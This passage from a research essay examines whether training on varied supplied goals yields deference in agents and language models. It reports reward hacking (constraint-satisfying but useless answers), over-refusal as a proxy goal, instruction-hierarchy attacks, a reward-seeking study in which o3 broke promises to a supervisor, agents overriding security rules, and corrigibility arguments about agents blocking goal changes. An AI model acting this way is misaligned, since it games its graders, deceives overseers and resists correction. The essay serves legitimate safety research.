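\max_{\theta,\, g}\Big[\max_{\pi'} V^{g}(\pi';\theta) - V^{g}(\pi;\theta)\Big],
$$

where $V^{g}(\pi;\theta)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$ when it receives goal $g$ and the reward depends on $g$. The second theorem should carry over, because one can treat the goal as part of the level and the agent can observe it.

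Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, built a system of this kind, called ATLAS. Its agents move through a grid of rooms containing keys, balls, squares and doors. Each task is a small diagram of steps, such as going to a ball and then to a red square, and a network turns the diagram into an input for the policy. ATLAS independently draws tasks with one to five steps and levels with up to six rooms. It then uses replay or ACCEL to keep the task-level pairs with high estimated regret. ACCEL can edit the task as well as the level, for example by changing one thing the agent has to do.

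Only 2.7% of the random pairs were solvable, since a task might require opening a red door in a level without one. Agents trained with domain randomization therefore learned almost nothing, while agents trained with either regret-based method did much better, including on 150 hand-designed problems. When the researchers made each task mention only objects in its level, 83.4% of pairs were solvable and domain randomization did about as well as the regret-based methods, with a success rate of about 92% on the hand-designed problems. Most of the regret-based methods' advantage had therefore come from finding solvable pairs.

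ATLAS shows that an adversary can choose goals and levels together. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues measured how often agents completed their tasks, but they did not train agents with a strong cue and then test them where the cue and the goal disagreed. It is therefore still an inference that choosing goals and levels together would prevent proxy goals.

The room with four balls shows why it might. Suppose the adversary can choose any pair of lamp colour and goal. If the agent always follows the lamp, the adversary chooses pairs in which the lamp is wrong, and if the agent learns to avoid the lamp's colour, the adversary chooses pairs in which the lamp is right. A goal-blind agent does best by picking one of the four colours at random, which gives it a regret of 0.75 on every pair. An agent that reads its goal has no regret. With the adversary choosing the pairs, reading the goal therefore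 lowers regret by the full 0.75 compared with the best goal-blind agent, even if the lamp was right 99% of the time in the original training distribution.

The adversary also has to control the scene, or it can't expose an agent that takes "red" to mean the north corner. If it can move the balls, it can put the red one in the south, and an agent that misreads "red" this way will get no reward.

In the same example, the method could fail in practice with the sampled estimator, because an agent that follows the lamp and has never succeeded when the lamp was wrong would appear to have no regret in those episodes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that a separate policy network could provide a better estimate of the best possible return, though this would help only if the second network did not also follow the lamp.

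Selecting for solvable pairs can also create new cues. One version of ATLAS starts with one-step tasks in single rooms that contain one object, so an agent can often guess which object the task involves without reading the task. The habit of guessing might persist in rooms with more objects, as early preferences did in Brown and Young's agents, which had no goal input. Still, that version of ATLAS finished with about the same success rate as the others.

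The guarantee covers only combinations that the adversary can choose. An adversary that chooses among four balls can make the agent do badly if it ignores or misreads the four colour words, but it gives the agent no experience of a goal such as leaving all the balls where they are.

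## Language models trained on varied written instructions

Sentences can express almost any goal, and a large language model has learned what most words mean before developers train it to follow instructions. Developers can so vary the goal much more widely than in XLand or with robots that receive written commands. They put an instruction in the prompt, let the model answer, and reward answers that follow the instruction.

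### Constraints that a program can check

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, trained models on constraints that a short program can check, such as a limit on the number of sentences. One training step works like this:

1. A program draws a request from a public collection, such as a request for a recipe, and adds one or more constraints at random. It avoids constraints that contradict each other.
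2. The model generates 16 answers to the same prompt.
3. A checking function for each constraint scores every answer, and the scores for an answer add up to its reward.
4. The learning algorithm compares the 16 rewards and adjusts the model's weights, making the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The comparison in the last step typically uses

$$
A_j = \frac{r_j - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r},
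$$

where $r_j$ is the reward of answer $j$, and $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the 16 rewards. If 4 of the 16 answers satisfy a single constraint, each of them gets a value of about 1.7 and each of the others about −0.6. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from the step.

Since the program adds the constraints at random, a model can infer almost nothing from the request about which ones apply. The request is like a lamp that is right only as often as chance. A model that ignores the constraints will satisfy some of them by luck, but it can do much better by reading them.

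Pyatkin and colleagues trained models on the 25 types of constraint in IFEval, an older benchmark, and on 29 new types. They then tested the models on their own benchmark, IFBench, which has 58 types that were not used in training. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after training.

| Model | IFEval (types seen in training) | IFBench (unseen types) |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 81.1 → 92.2 | 25.5 → 44.6 |
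| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 74.7 → 89.1 | 31.3 → 45.9 |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | 61.7 → 74.5 | 16.7 → 44.6 |

All three models improved by at least 14 percentage points on unseen instruction types, so they had learned more than how to follow the 54 types they practised. They did well on those 54 but still failed most of the IFBench prompts.

The researchers also tested whether more variety in training helped. Training on prompts with up to five or six constraints worked better than training on prompts with up to three, although no prompt in IFEval or IFBench has more than three. Adding more of the IFEval constraint types to the 29 new ones mainly improved IFEval scores and had less effect on IFBench scores.

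In another experiment, they varied the numbers inside the constraints. For example, one group of models was trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested on limits of 1 to 20. These models consistently did worse than models trained on the test range. Models trained on a wider range that included the test range did at least about as well as models trained on the test range alone. A model that had simply learned to obey the stated number should not have needed practice with that range, though writing 10 sentences may also take somewhat different skills from writing 30.

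In 2025, leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench. According to Price Per Token (2026), which republishes data from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, the best score in early December 2026 was 82.9%, by MiniMax M3. The average over 242 models was 50.0%. But the benchmark's constraints have been public since 2025, and developers can train on similar ones, so a high score is now weaker evidence that a model obeys unfamiliar instructions.

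Developers have also begun to vary when an instruction applies. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training conversations in which a simulated user introduces instructions, makes some conditional, and later replaces others. A model that keeps following its first instruction after the user replaces it loses reward. Training on these conversations and on single prompts raised the model's IFBench score by 24.7%.

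### Meeting the constraint and neglecting the request

In this kind of training, the supplied goal consists of a request and some constraints, but the reward depends only on the constraints. A model can therefore earn full reward for text that satisfies every constraint but doesn't answer the request. By the earlier formula for the value of reading a goal, the model gains a lot from reading the constraints and nothing from reading the request.

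One of Pyatkin and colleagues' trained models was given a mathematics problem about how far a flower shop should cut its prices, and was told to write at least 972 words, include certain keywords and highlight at least six sections. The model repeatedly wrote the keywords in bold and did not solve the problem.

The researchers say that training on constraints generally changes which part of the prompt models favour. Asked for a recipe that uses no word twice, many ordinary models write a good recipe but break the rule, while models trained on constraints tend to keep it. The training made models obey instructions that go against their usual way of writing, but their answers to the underlying request got worse. When GPT-4.1 rated only how well answers addressed that request, it gave higher ratings to the model from before the training.

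Much stronger models have the same problem. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a request, and three other language models rated its answer 9.33 out of 10 on average. When the researchers added the constraint that the answer must contain exactly five numbers, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which passed the check but was rated 2.00. Among the frontier models they tested, those that satisfied more constraints tended to give worse answers to the requests.

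Yoon and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning causes this by training Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without a reasoning stage, and Tülu 3 8B. The models' average constraint score on IFBench rose from 26.98 to 44.93 out of 100, while the average quality of their answers fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. On prompts where a model failed the constraint check before training and passed it afterwards, quality fell by 2.05 points.

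The trained models beat the originals in only 14 of 45 comparisons on three benchmarks that test broader instructions and grade answers against written criteria. Training on checkable constraints can therefore make a model better at unseen constraints of the same general kind but worse at following instructions in the ordinary sense.

#### Putting the request into the reward

Pyatkin and colleagues added a second reward from a model that rates the general quality of answers. An answer that satisfied at least one constraint gained 1 point if its rating was above a threshold and lost 0.5 otherwise. Tülu's score on a test of general chat ability, which had fallen from 33.5 to 21.3, recovered to 31.6. But its IFBench score was only 30, compared with 44.6 without the second reward. A good part of the original gain seems to have depended on neglecting the request, though the two runs also differed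 in other settings.

Yoon and colleagues' solution uses the model's own idea of a reasonable answer. For a request $x$, constraints $c$ and an answer $y$,

$$
\log p(y \mid x, c) = \log p(c \mid x, y) + \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(c \mid x).
$$

The checking functions measure something like the first term on the right, namely whether the answer satisfies the constraints. The second term, which ordinary training leaves out, is how probable the answer would be if the prompt contained only the request. The last term does not depend on the answer.

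Rewarding the second term directly led to repetitive text, because repeated phrases are very predictable. So the researchers had the untrained model write two reference answers, one to the request with its constraints and one to the request alone. For each answer in training, they calculated the average probability of its words given the request alone. An answer got a small bonus if this average fell between those of the two references and the answer satisfied at least one constraint. Answers above this range got no reward at all. Average constraint scores then rose to 34.64, less than with ordinary training, but quality stayed at 4.59. The models also beat the originals in 40 of the 45 comparisons on broader instructions.

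Another approach is to check the content. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) generated tasks that ask for a document with a given outline. Some constraints concern form, such as writing one section in German, and others specify what a section must discuss. A language model judges the content, and the reward depends on both the outline and these constraints. A text that meets every requirement of form but says nothing meaningful earns almost no reward. Goldstein and colleagues found that training on Pyatkin and colleagues' constraints barely improved scores on such tasks and often led to reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing what the designers wanted. Training on their own tasks improved scores a lot and led to much less reward hacking. However, the judge is imperfect. Its F1 score against human ratings, which accounts for both false alarms and misses,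 is 0.73, so models may still learn to get high scores from the judge without following the instruction.

Goldstein and colleagues' benchmark also measures how well current models follow many instructions at once. When each constraint applied to one section, GPT-5.5 scored 0.96 and Kimi K3 scored 0.95. When the constraints applied to the whole document, GPT-5.5 scored 0.71 and Kimi K3 scored 0.84, even with far fewer constraints.

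*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) provides the most encouraging evidence about training of this kind. It used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B on about 900 prompts, with a typical prompt having 19 criteria written by experts. Training used only single prompts, but the model's score for remembering instructions over a conversation rose from 23.6% to 45.7%. The paper suggests that keeping track of many requirements is the same skill whether they arrive together or one at a time.

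### Safety policies in the prompt

A constraint on word count rarely opposes anything a model has learned to care about in its answers. Safety rules often do, because developers train most assistants to refuse certain requests whatever the prompt contains. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Safety Alignment*, instead trained models to follow whichever safety policy they received. (A safety policy here is a written set of rules, not a rule for choosing actions.)

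Their safety policies state which kinds of risky content the model may produce. Eight categories of risk, such as violence and violations of privacy, give 256 possible combinations of permissions. Ten templates turn each combination into text, which makes 2,560 possible policies. The researchers paired each training request with four of these policies. For example, one permitted none of the risks in the request, and another permitted all of them plus others.

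The same request appeared with different rules that called for different answers, so a model could not tell from the request alone whether to comply. Most of the robots' training data lacked this pairing.

The training used pairs of answers instead of online reinforcement learning. For each request and safety policy, the researchers generated several answers and had a language model identify the risks in each one. They gave an answer a small penalty for each permitted risk, a larger one for failing to address the request, and the largest for each forbidden risk. They first trained the model to imitate the better answers, then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one.

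To test generalization, they held out the categories of weapons, drugs and sexual content from training. Their main score is an answer's helpfulness, from 0 to 1, made negative if the answer violates the safety policy. A refusal scores 0 because its helpfulness is 0. The table compares Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before and after training, with the safety policy in the prompt both times.

| | Seen safety policies | Unseen safety policies |
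|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.182 → 0.408 | 0.091 → 0.293 |
| Helpful answers that complied | 23.7% → 52.0% | 14.7% → 42.8% |
| Helpful answers that broke the rules | 2.0% → 5.2% | 2.9% → 8.0% |

The score rose almost as much for unseen safety policies (0.202) as for seen ones (0.226), so the training evidently taught the model something about permissions in general. But the last row shows that the model also broke unfamiliar rules more often than before, probably in part because it refused less. An 8% violation rate is high if the rule forbids something dangerous.

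Some examples show the model going against its usual behaviour. One safety policy, written for a public prosecutor, allowed discussion of bias in the choice of victims. When asked why all the targets in a case were male students of colour, the original Llama model refused to answer, even with example answers in its prompt. The trained model discussed a possible hate crime and other explanations. Another policy, written for a publisher, instead forbade alcoholic drinks. When asked for a story about a character who opens a bar, the trained model wrote about one that served juice, coffee and tea.

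Removing a model's usual behaviour is not enough to make it follow new rules. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o whose safety training they had largely undone. It still followed ordinary instructions well, but 24.1% of its answers under the seen safety policies were helpful and broke the rules. The original models therefore did not fail only because they were reluctant to answer.

Zhang and colleagues did not compare training on many safety policies with training on a few, so their results don't show how much the variety contributed. *UniGuard* (2026) tested the effect of adding safety policies, but in a small model that judges whether something is safe instead of answering requests. The additional policies raised the model's score from 64.78 to 70.26 on a benchmark from the same domain and led to minor improvements on two other benchmarks.

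These models can also learn to rely on patterns in how a prompt presents the rules. If the relevant safety policy always came first in a list, a model could learn to always apply the first policy, just as an agent could learn that "red" means the north corner. *RePolicy* (2026) therefore varies the order and labels of the safety policies during training and adds irrelevant ones as decoys.

Reinforcement learning on safety policies also requires a reward that changes correctly with the rules. Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model for this purpose in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*. Its F1 score was 94.6% on Zhang and colleagues' hand-written safety policies, but 75.8% on another benchmark. A model trained with such a reward on unfamiliar rules could learn some of the reward model's mistakes.

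### Instructions from different sources

In practice, a prompt may contain more than the single set of instructions assumed so far. It may include text from the company that provides the model, a developer who uses it in a product, the user, and web pages or other tool output. An instruction hierarchy determines which instructions the model should follow when they conflict.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, use the order system, developer, user, tool, where the system message comes from the provider. Let $C_i$ be the set of answers that the instructions at level $i$ allow, and let $B_0$ contain all possible answers. Going down the order, the set of acceptable answers becomes

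$$
B_i =
\begin{cases}
B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if some answer satisfies both,} \\
B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}
$$

For example, the system message may ban the word "pixel" while the user asks what a pixel is. The model can satisfy both by explaining what a picture element is. If the user insists on an answer containing the banned word, the model should ignore that demand.

Guo and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train GPT-5-Mini on such conflicts. Each task has a simple high-priority instruction, such as never revealing a PIN, and a program that checks whether the answer complies. A second language model writes a low-priority message intended to make GPT-5-Mini disobey the instruction, and can test several drafts on the current version of GPT-5-Mini before submitting one. GPT-5-Mini then generates several answers, the program scores them, and the algorithm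 uses the scores to update GPT-5-Mini's weights.

The second model has much the same role as the adversary that chose mazes by regret. Here, the researchers kept the tasks easy enough that a model with the right priorities could reliably succeed, so a low reward usually meant high regret.

#### How far the training generalized

Average performance rose from 84.1% to 94.1% on 16 benchmarks, only some of which used tasks like those in training. In OpenAI's tests of general conversations, the score for conflicts between system and user messages rose from 0.84 to 0.95, and the score for conflicts between developer and user messages rose from 0.83 to 0.95. The score for conflicts between system and developer messages stayed at 0.86.

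The training also made the model better at following safety policies, even though programs can't reliably check most safety rules the way they can check the training tasks. With a safety policy in its system message, GPT-5-Mini's rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. It did slightly worse in ordinary conversation, where its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%.

After the training, people who could keep revising their messages still succeeded in attacking the model in 11.7% of tasks, down from 36.2% before. When the researchers trained a separate model to attack the finished one, the attacker's success rate gradually rose.

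#### Refusal as a proxy goal

A model trained to obey the higher-priority instruction could instead learn to always refuse. If every training task forbids the model to reveal something, a model that always refuses passes every check. Guo and colleagues therefore included harmless requests that look forbidden, such as ones about a password that the system message describes as not confidential. Refusing these requests lowers the model's reward, so they distinguish obeying the instruction from always refusing.

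A version trained without these tasks resisted conflicting instructions slightly better, averaging 0.957 compared with 0.941. But it scored lower on avoiding needless refusals (0.831 compared with 0.950) and on helpfulness in safety tests (0.613 compared with 0.773). Someone who measured only resistance to conflicting instructions would have preferred this version, even though it had learned the proxy more strongly.

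*Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) addresses a similar problem by making only half of the user messages conflict with the system message. When they conflict, the model should reject the conflicting parts and help with the rest. A model that habitually ignored the user would therefore lose reward even on many of the prompts with conflicts.

#### Adding a new type of conflict

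*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether variety helps. It found that the existing training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA included conflicts over how to do a task and conflicts between a task and a restriction, but none between two different tasks.

The researchers generated 9,544 examples of the missing type. In one, the system message contains an instruction to put the user's message inside XML tags, and the user's message contains an instruction to swap upper and lower case in the system message. The model should put tags around the user's instruction without carrying it out. Programs can produce both the right and wrong answers, and the researchers used DPO to train the model to prefer the right ones.

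The main measure divides a model's performance with conflicts by its performance on the same kind of task without them. On realistic tasks unlike those in training, Qwen3.5-9B improved by 34.3 percentage points and Gemma4-12B-it by 19.4. In one test, the original Qwen model analysed a software repository and tried to run an installation command it found in a file. After training, it summarized the repository and asked before running anything.

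Adding the new examples to 6,306 existing ones improved the two models by 18.0 and 10.5 points compared with the existing examples alone. This supports the claim that variety helps, but the combined set was two and a half times as large. A comparison with an equally large set of the old types of conflict would have separated the effect of variety from that of size. The models sometimes did better with a conflict than without one. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had become too defensive and that training should include more ordinary prompts.

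#### Who counts as a higher authority

In most such training, an instruction's priority depends on a fixed label. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) criticizes this and argues that each instruction should have its own priority, based on how far the system trusts its source. A model trained only on the usual labels may have learned to obey whatever follows the "system" label. Tests that use the same labels could not distinguish this from an understanding of authority.

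The difference matters when a message comes from a source that the usual order doesn't list separately. Chen and colleagues cite the 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some of the agents treated messages from other agents as permission to override the security rules in their system messages.

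## Does following a supplied goal amount to deference?

Even if designers solved all these problems, so that no cue revealed the goal and the agent correctly read every goal it received in training, its behaviour would still fit several dispositions, not all of them deference. Designers might avoid this uncertainty by building an AI that gets its values from people by design, instead of hoping that training will produce one.

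### Leaving the utility function to people

A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, and an agent that maximizes it chooses the plan with the highest expected number. One proposal is to have people supply these numbers while the AI runs. The idea comes from debugging, where a programmer who can't get one function to work can pause the program whenever it reaches that function, work out a sensible value by hand, type it in and let the program continue. Similarly, an AI could send a person a description of a possible outcome, wait for a reply, and use the reply as the outcome's utility.

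People answer slowly, so the AI would do most of its searching without them. It would learn a fast approximation of their answers, find a plan that scores well on it, and then ask people about the plan's results. It would also ask about any outcome that has a high impact or that the approximation predicts with low confidence, and it would use each answer to correct the approximation. Nobody would have to write down human values in advance, and the AI's own code would make it accept corrections.

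Equating following a supplied goal with deference assumes that the AI has a planner with a separate slot for its values. *AGI will have learnt reward models* (2022) describes such a design, in which any planner can work with any utility function as long as the inputs and outputs fit. Training a network on varied goals doesn't necessarily produce such a slot. As the forum post *We cannot directly choose an AGI’s utility function* points out, the goal in reinforcement learning is part of the training process, and the resulting agent may pursue something else.

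Even with a slot for a goal, an AI may lack the concepts that people would use to fill it. This is less of a problem for a Go-playing program, which represents positions on the board. People can label many obviously winning positions as valuable even if they can't define winning. But an AI in the real world starts with raw sensor data and develops whatever concepts help it predict and act. It could become very capable without any concept that matches what people care about.

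A defender of the proposal could reply that if the AI has a detailed model of the world and people can interpret it, they can translate their concepts into the AI's. If they can't even work out from the model whether a plan destroys the world, it isn't really interpretable. The defender could also suggest that people refuse to rate descriptions they find confusing or too vague. People wouldn't rate "The AI makes a lot of paperclips", for example, because it leaves out whether the Earth survives. The AI would then need concepts that people understand before it could get any ratings.

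Refusing to answer helps when people can see that a description is inadequate, but not when it is clear and wrong. Suppose the AI uses "the red ball" to mean whatever lies in the north corner. It describes a plan to fetch the red ball, a person who wants the red ball rates the plan highly, and the AI fetches a different object from the north corner. So the AI also needs to have learned the right concepts. One commenter on *We cannot directly choose an AGI's utility function* expected designers to be able to locate a small set of everyday concepts in an AI's model of the world, with separate work for each. The commenter thought sand would be easier to locate than goodness.

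### Valuing the goal or reading it for the reward

An agent with the right concepts might pursue its supplied goal because it values what the goal describes, or because it wants reward and can use the goal to work out how to get it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, distinguishes two ways a network can come to represent the objective that training rewards. The network may *internalize* the objective and so pursue it, or it may only *model* the objective, knowing what earns reward but possibly using that knowledge to pursue another goal.

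Information about the objective can enter a network through changes to its weights or through its input, and a supplied goal enters through the input. If the designers draw the goal at random, the weights can't specify that today's goal is, say, the red ball. A deferential agent therefore needs an objective that points to its input, which Hubinger and colleagues call corrigible alignment. They worry about deceptive alignment, in which an agent follows the objective during training only to protect a different goal of its own.

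They illustrate this with a robot whose goal is to reach corner B, but which is rewarded in training for going to corner A. It will run five times, and training can change its goal only after each of the first two runs. If it goes to B on the first run, training changes its goal and it reaches B only that one time. If it goes to A on the first two runs, training doesn't change its goal, and it can go to B on the remaining three.

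An agent can reason like this only if it has a goal that extends beyond the next training update, understands to some degree that training is selecting it, and expects the selection to end. It is hard to see how an XLand agent could have met these conditions. It never saw its reward, and pursuing the goal it was given was probably the easiest way for it to do well. Hubinger and colleagues add that looking for chances to pursue a different goal takes computation that an agent could use for its task.

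On the other side, they argue that once an agent models the training objective well enough to score highly, training puts little pressure on the agent's own objective to change. Far more wrong objectives than right ones fit the training data, so the objective that remains is probably wrong. They also note that a network can be simpler if it reads the objective from its surroundings instead of storing it. But this favours corrigible and deceptive alignment equally.

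An agent can read its goal in order to earn reward, even if it has no long-term plan. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. They warn that more varied training may not remove reward-seeking, because a model that correctly anticipates the grader earns as much reward as one that does what its developers intend.

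This problem is harder than the one with the lamp. Designers can expose an agent that follows the lamp by including episodes in which the lamp is wrong. They would need episodes in which the reward is wrong to expose an agent that follows the reward, but that agent would earn more in those episodes. Selecting levels by regret doesn't help either, since the program measures regret with the same reward.

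#### Changing what the model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, left the reward alone and changed the model's beliefs about it. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards completing the task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers avoided the simpler method of stating the preferences in the prompt because models sometimes recognize such a prompt as a test and choose the answer they think the testers want.

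The conflict between the grader's preferences and the leadership's also matters, because a model that learned only that the grader favors honesty might infer that the developers do too and become more honest for their sake.

The researchers then gave each copy a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool. It could complete the task only by breaking that promise. The researchers tested an early and a late version of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from a training run without safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

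| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In one transcript, the late version recalled that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure. It reasoned that the tests would fail if it kept its word, and then it made the promise and broke it. The versions differed similarly in a second task, about falsifying reports. In coding tasks where only code style was at stake, the influence of the grader's supposed preferences also grew during training, while the outcomes of conflicts between other authorities, such as users and EU law, changed comparatively little.

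The late version's honesty evidently depended a good deal on what it thought would earn reward. The result applies to coding and similar tasks, and the trend was weak on some of them. It also doesn't show how the released model behaves, since these versions had no safety training. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that agents that attacked outside systems during a test seemed to do so mainly to understand how the test was scored.

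The experiment tested whose wishes the model serves when it has learned those wishes from documents. A test of supplied goals would state the goal in the prompt and use the documents only to change what the model believes about the grader. Højmark and colleagues give one example close to this, though they chose it as an illustration. A user asked for an odd number, accompanying data indicated that the grader rewarded even numbers, and the model satisfied the grader instead of the user.

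### Goals unlike those in training

An agent that values its supplied goals might value only the kinds of goals it has encountered. But Ngo and colleagues suggest that a general rule of following instructions may be simpler to learn. Language models trained on some types of constraint also improved on others.

A rule that makes an exception for unfamiliar goals would earn the same reward in training as a rule that follows every goal. Suppose an agent is trained only to fetch whichever of four balls its input describes, and someone then asks it to leave all the balls where they are. If the agent had learned "do what the input describes, and if in doubt fetch a ball", it would fetch one.

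Hubinger and colleagues argue that training may make a network value things that have usually been useful, because working out from scratch what helps with an objective takes computation. They compare this with evolution, which gave people a desire for food and company instead of a desire to spread their genes. Varying the goals wouldn't remove a desire for something that helps with all of them, such as keys.

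They also consider choosing training situations adversarially from a very wide range. For this to work, every wrong objective that is easier to learn than the right one must fail in at least one training situation. If objectives that take fewer bits to write down are easier to learn, a 20-bit objective has about a million shorter alternatives, and a 40-bit objective has about a trillion. One situation can eliminate many alternatives at once, so training doesn't necessarily need a trillion situations. But situations with familiar goals can't eliminate a rule that fails only with unfamiliar goals.

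Testing an agent on more goals from the same family has the same limit. If it succeeds at 300 randomly chosen new goals from the family, one can be fairly confident that it would fail at no more than about 1% of the others, but this is not evidence of how it would handle a goal from outside the family.

A better test would compare two unfamiliar goals of similar difficulty, one that fits the habits the agent learned in training and one that opposes them. In the room with four balls, these could be "fetch the red ball, then the blue one" and "leave the balls where they are". An agent that doesn't understand new goals should fail at both, while an agent held back by its habits should fail only at the second. If the agent fails at either goal, a little training on that goal would help show whether it lacked the ability.

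Researchers have run parts of this test, but the new constraints in Pyatkin and colleagues' study and the new safety policies in Zhang and colleagues' study resembled those used in training. Frans and colleagues' agents tended to do worse on unfamiliar families of reward functions, but a lower score doesn't show whether an agent misunderstood the new objective or pursued an old one.

### Changing the goal midway

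People may also want to change an agent's goal while it is working. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) explains why an agent might resist. An agent that maximizes a utility function $U$ also judges changes to its own goals by $U$. It will usually achieve less of $U$ if it starts to pursue something else, so it has a reason to prevent the change, even if it knows its programmers meant to give it the other goal. Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with such corrections.

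Their example is a shutdown button, but the same reasoning applies to a switch between goals. Suppose an agent expects 10 units of utility if it keeps its current goal, and the designers have arranged for it to get $c$ if people switch it to another. There is a 50% chance of a switch. The agent can lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%, and either costs it 1 unit if it keeps its goal. Its expected utilities are

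$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{do nothing:}\quad & 0.5 \times 10 + 0.5c = 5 + 0.5c,\\
\text{prevent the switch:}\quad & 0.9 \times 9 + 0.1c = 8.1 + 0.1c,\\
\text{cause the switch:}\quad & 0.1 \times 9 + 0.9c = 0.9 + 0.9c.
\end{aligned}
$$

If $c$ is below 7.75, the agent does better by preventing the switch than by doing nothing, and if $c$ is above 10.25, it does better by causing the switch. The designers have to keep $c$ between these values, although the 10 may change while the agent works. If the agent lost less by interfering, the safe range would be narrower.

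#### Utility indifference

Stuart Armstrong, one of the authors of *Corrigibility*, proposed a method called utility indifference that adjusts $c$ automatically. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry in an online reference work, gives three requirements for a switch between two utility functions: the agent should want to keep the switch working, should not want to prevent its use, and should not want to cause it. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent has a normal utility function $U_N$ and another, $U_S$, that applies after the switch. If the switch happens, the agent gets $U_S + f(a)$, where $a$ is its earlier action and

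$$
f(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no switch}; a] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{switch}; a].
$$

The first term credits the agent with what it would have achieved without the switch, and the second subtracts what it expects to gain from the switch. In the example, doing nothing is now worth 10 whether or not the switch happens, and interfering to make the switch more or less likely is worth 9. The agent therefore never accepts a loss to change the chance of a switch. After a switch, it behaves as $U_S$ requires, because $f(a)$ doesn't depend on anything it does afterward.

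The method still fails in two ways. First, an indifferent agent won't give up anything to keep the switch working. Suppose it writes software to control heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machines respond to a shutdown command takes a little effort, and because of the compensation the agent gains nothing from that effort, so it leaves the shutdown command out.

The agent also has an incentive to "manage the news". Suppose a coin toss will give it 10 for heads and nothing for tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button goes unpressed only on heads, so the compensation for a press is 10. The agent then expects 10 whichever way the coin lands, so it builds the arm.

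Later proposals fix some of this. *Human Control* (2023) describes causal indifference, which calculates utility as if something outside the agent's control had set the instruction. This gives the agent a reason to prepare for every possible instruction and to avoid building machines that ignore shutdown commands, but no reason to keep people properly informed. The philosopher Simon Goldstein proposes an agent that maximizes expected satisfaction across its present and future utility functions, so it already gives some weight to the goals people may set later.

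#### What training with fixed goals leaves open

This argument applies to an agent that maximizes a known function and foresees the switch. A trained agent that takes its goal as input might not have this problem. If it has learned to do whatever its input currently describes, a new goal doesn't change its objective, just as a new address doesn't change a taxi driver's job. But if the goal never changed within a training episode, the agent might equally have learned to read the goal at the start and pursue it until the episode ends.

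Stooke and colleagues' experiment in XLand favours the first possibility, since the old goal had no apparent effect on the agent once they had replaced it. However, the agent couldn't foresee or influence the change. An agent that plans ahead using only its current goal would try to stop a new goal from arriving, but would still follow it if it arrived.

Training with goals that change midway wouldn't necessarily solve this. Suppose the reward always follows the goal currently shown, and the agent earns 0.2 per step under its present goal but could earn 0.8 under the next. If the agent can influence the change, it earns more by causing the change early, or, with the rewards reversed, by delaying it. This is the problem of setting $c$ again. Some language models now train on conversations in which the user replaces an instruction, but these models normally can't stop the user from sending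 the next message.

The XLand experiment tested only whether the agent followed the new goal. A test of deference would tell an agent that its goal is about to change and give it an easy way to block the change. The experimenters would compare how often the agent uses the block when the new goal is easier, when it is harder, and when no change is coming. Language models are better subjects than XLand agents because they can understand a written description of the block. An XLand agent would have to learn what the block does through training, and the reward used in that training would also teach it whether to use the block.

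### Who writes the goal, and how well

If an agent does whatever its goal input describes, whoever controls the input controls the agent. Training doesn't determine what the agent will do when somebody other than its designers gets access, because the designers write every goal during training, so serving them and serving whatever appears in the input lead to the same behaviour. This makes it difficult to treat this as an ordinary security problem, to be solved with passwords and access rules. The argument for doing so is that an obedient agent is at least predictable, while one that judged for itself who deserved obedience could turn against its rightful owners.

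The agent itself could set the goal. Suppose the room has a keyboard that sets the goal, the current goal is "red", and the agent is holding the blue ball. If the agent cares about satisfying whatever its input describes, typing "blue" is quicker than fetching the red ball. Caring only about the red ball would remove its reason to type "blue", but would give it a reason to stop a person from typing it.

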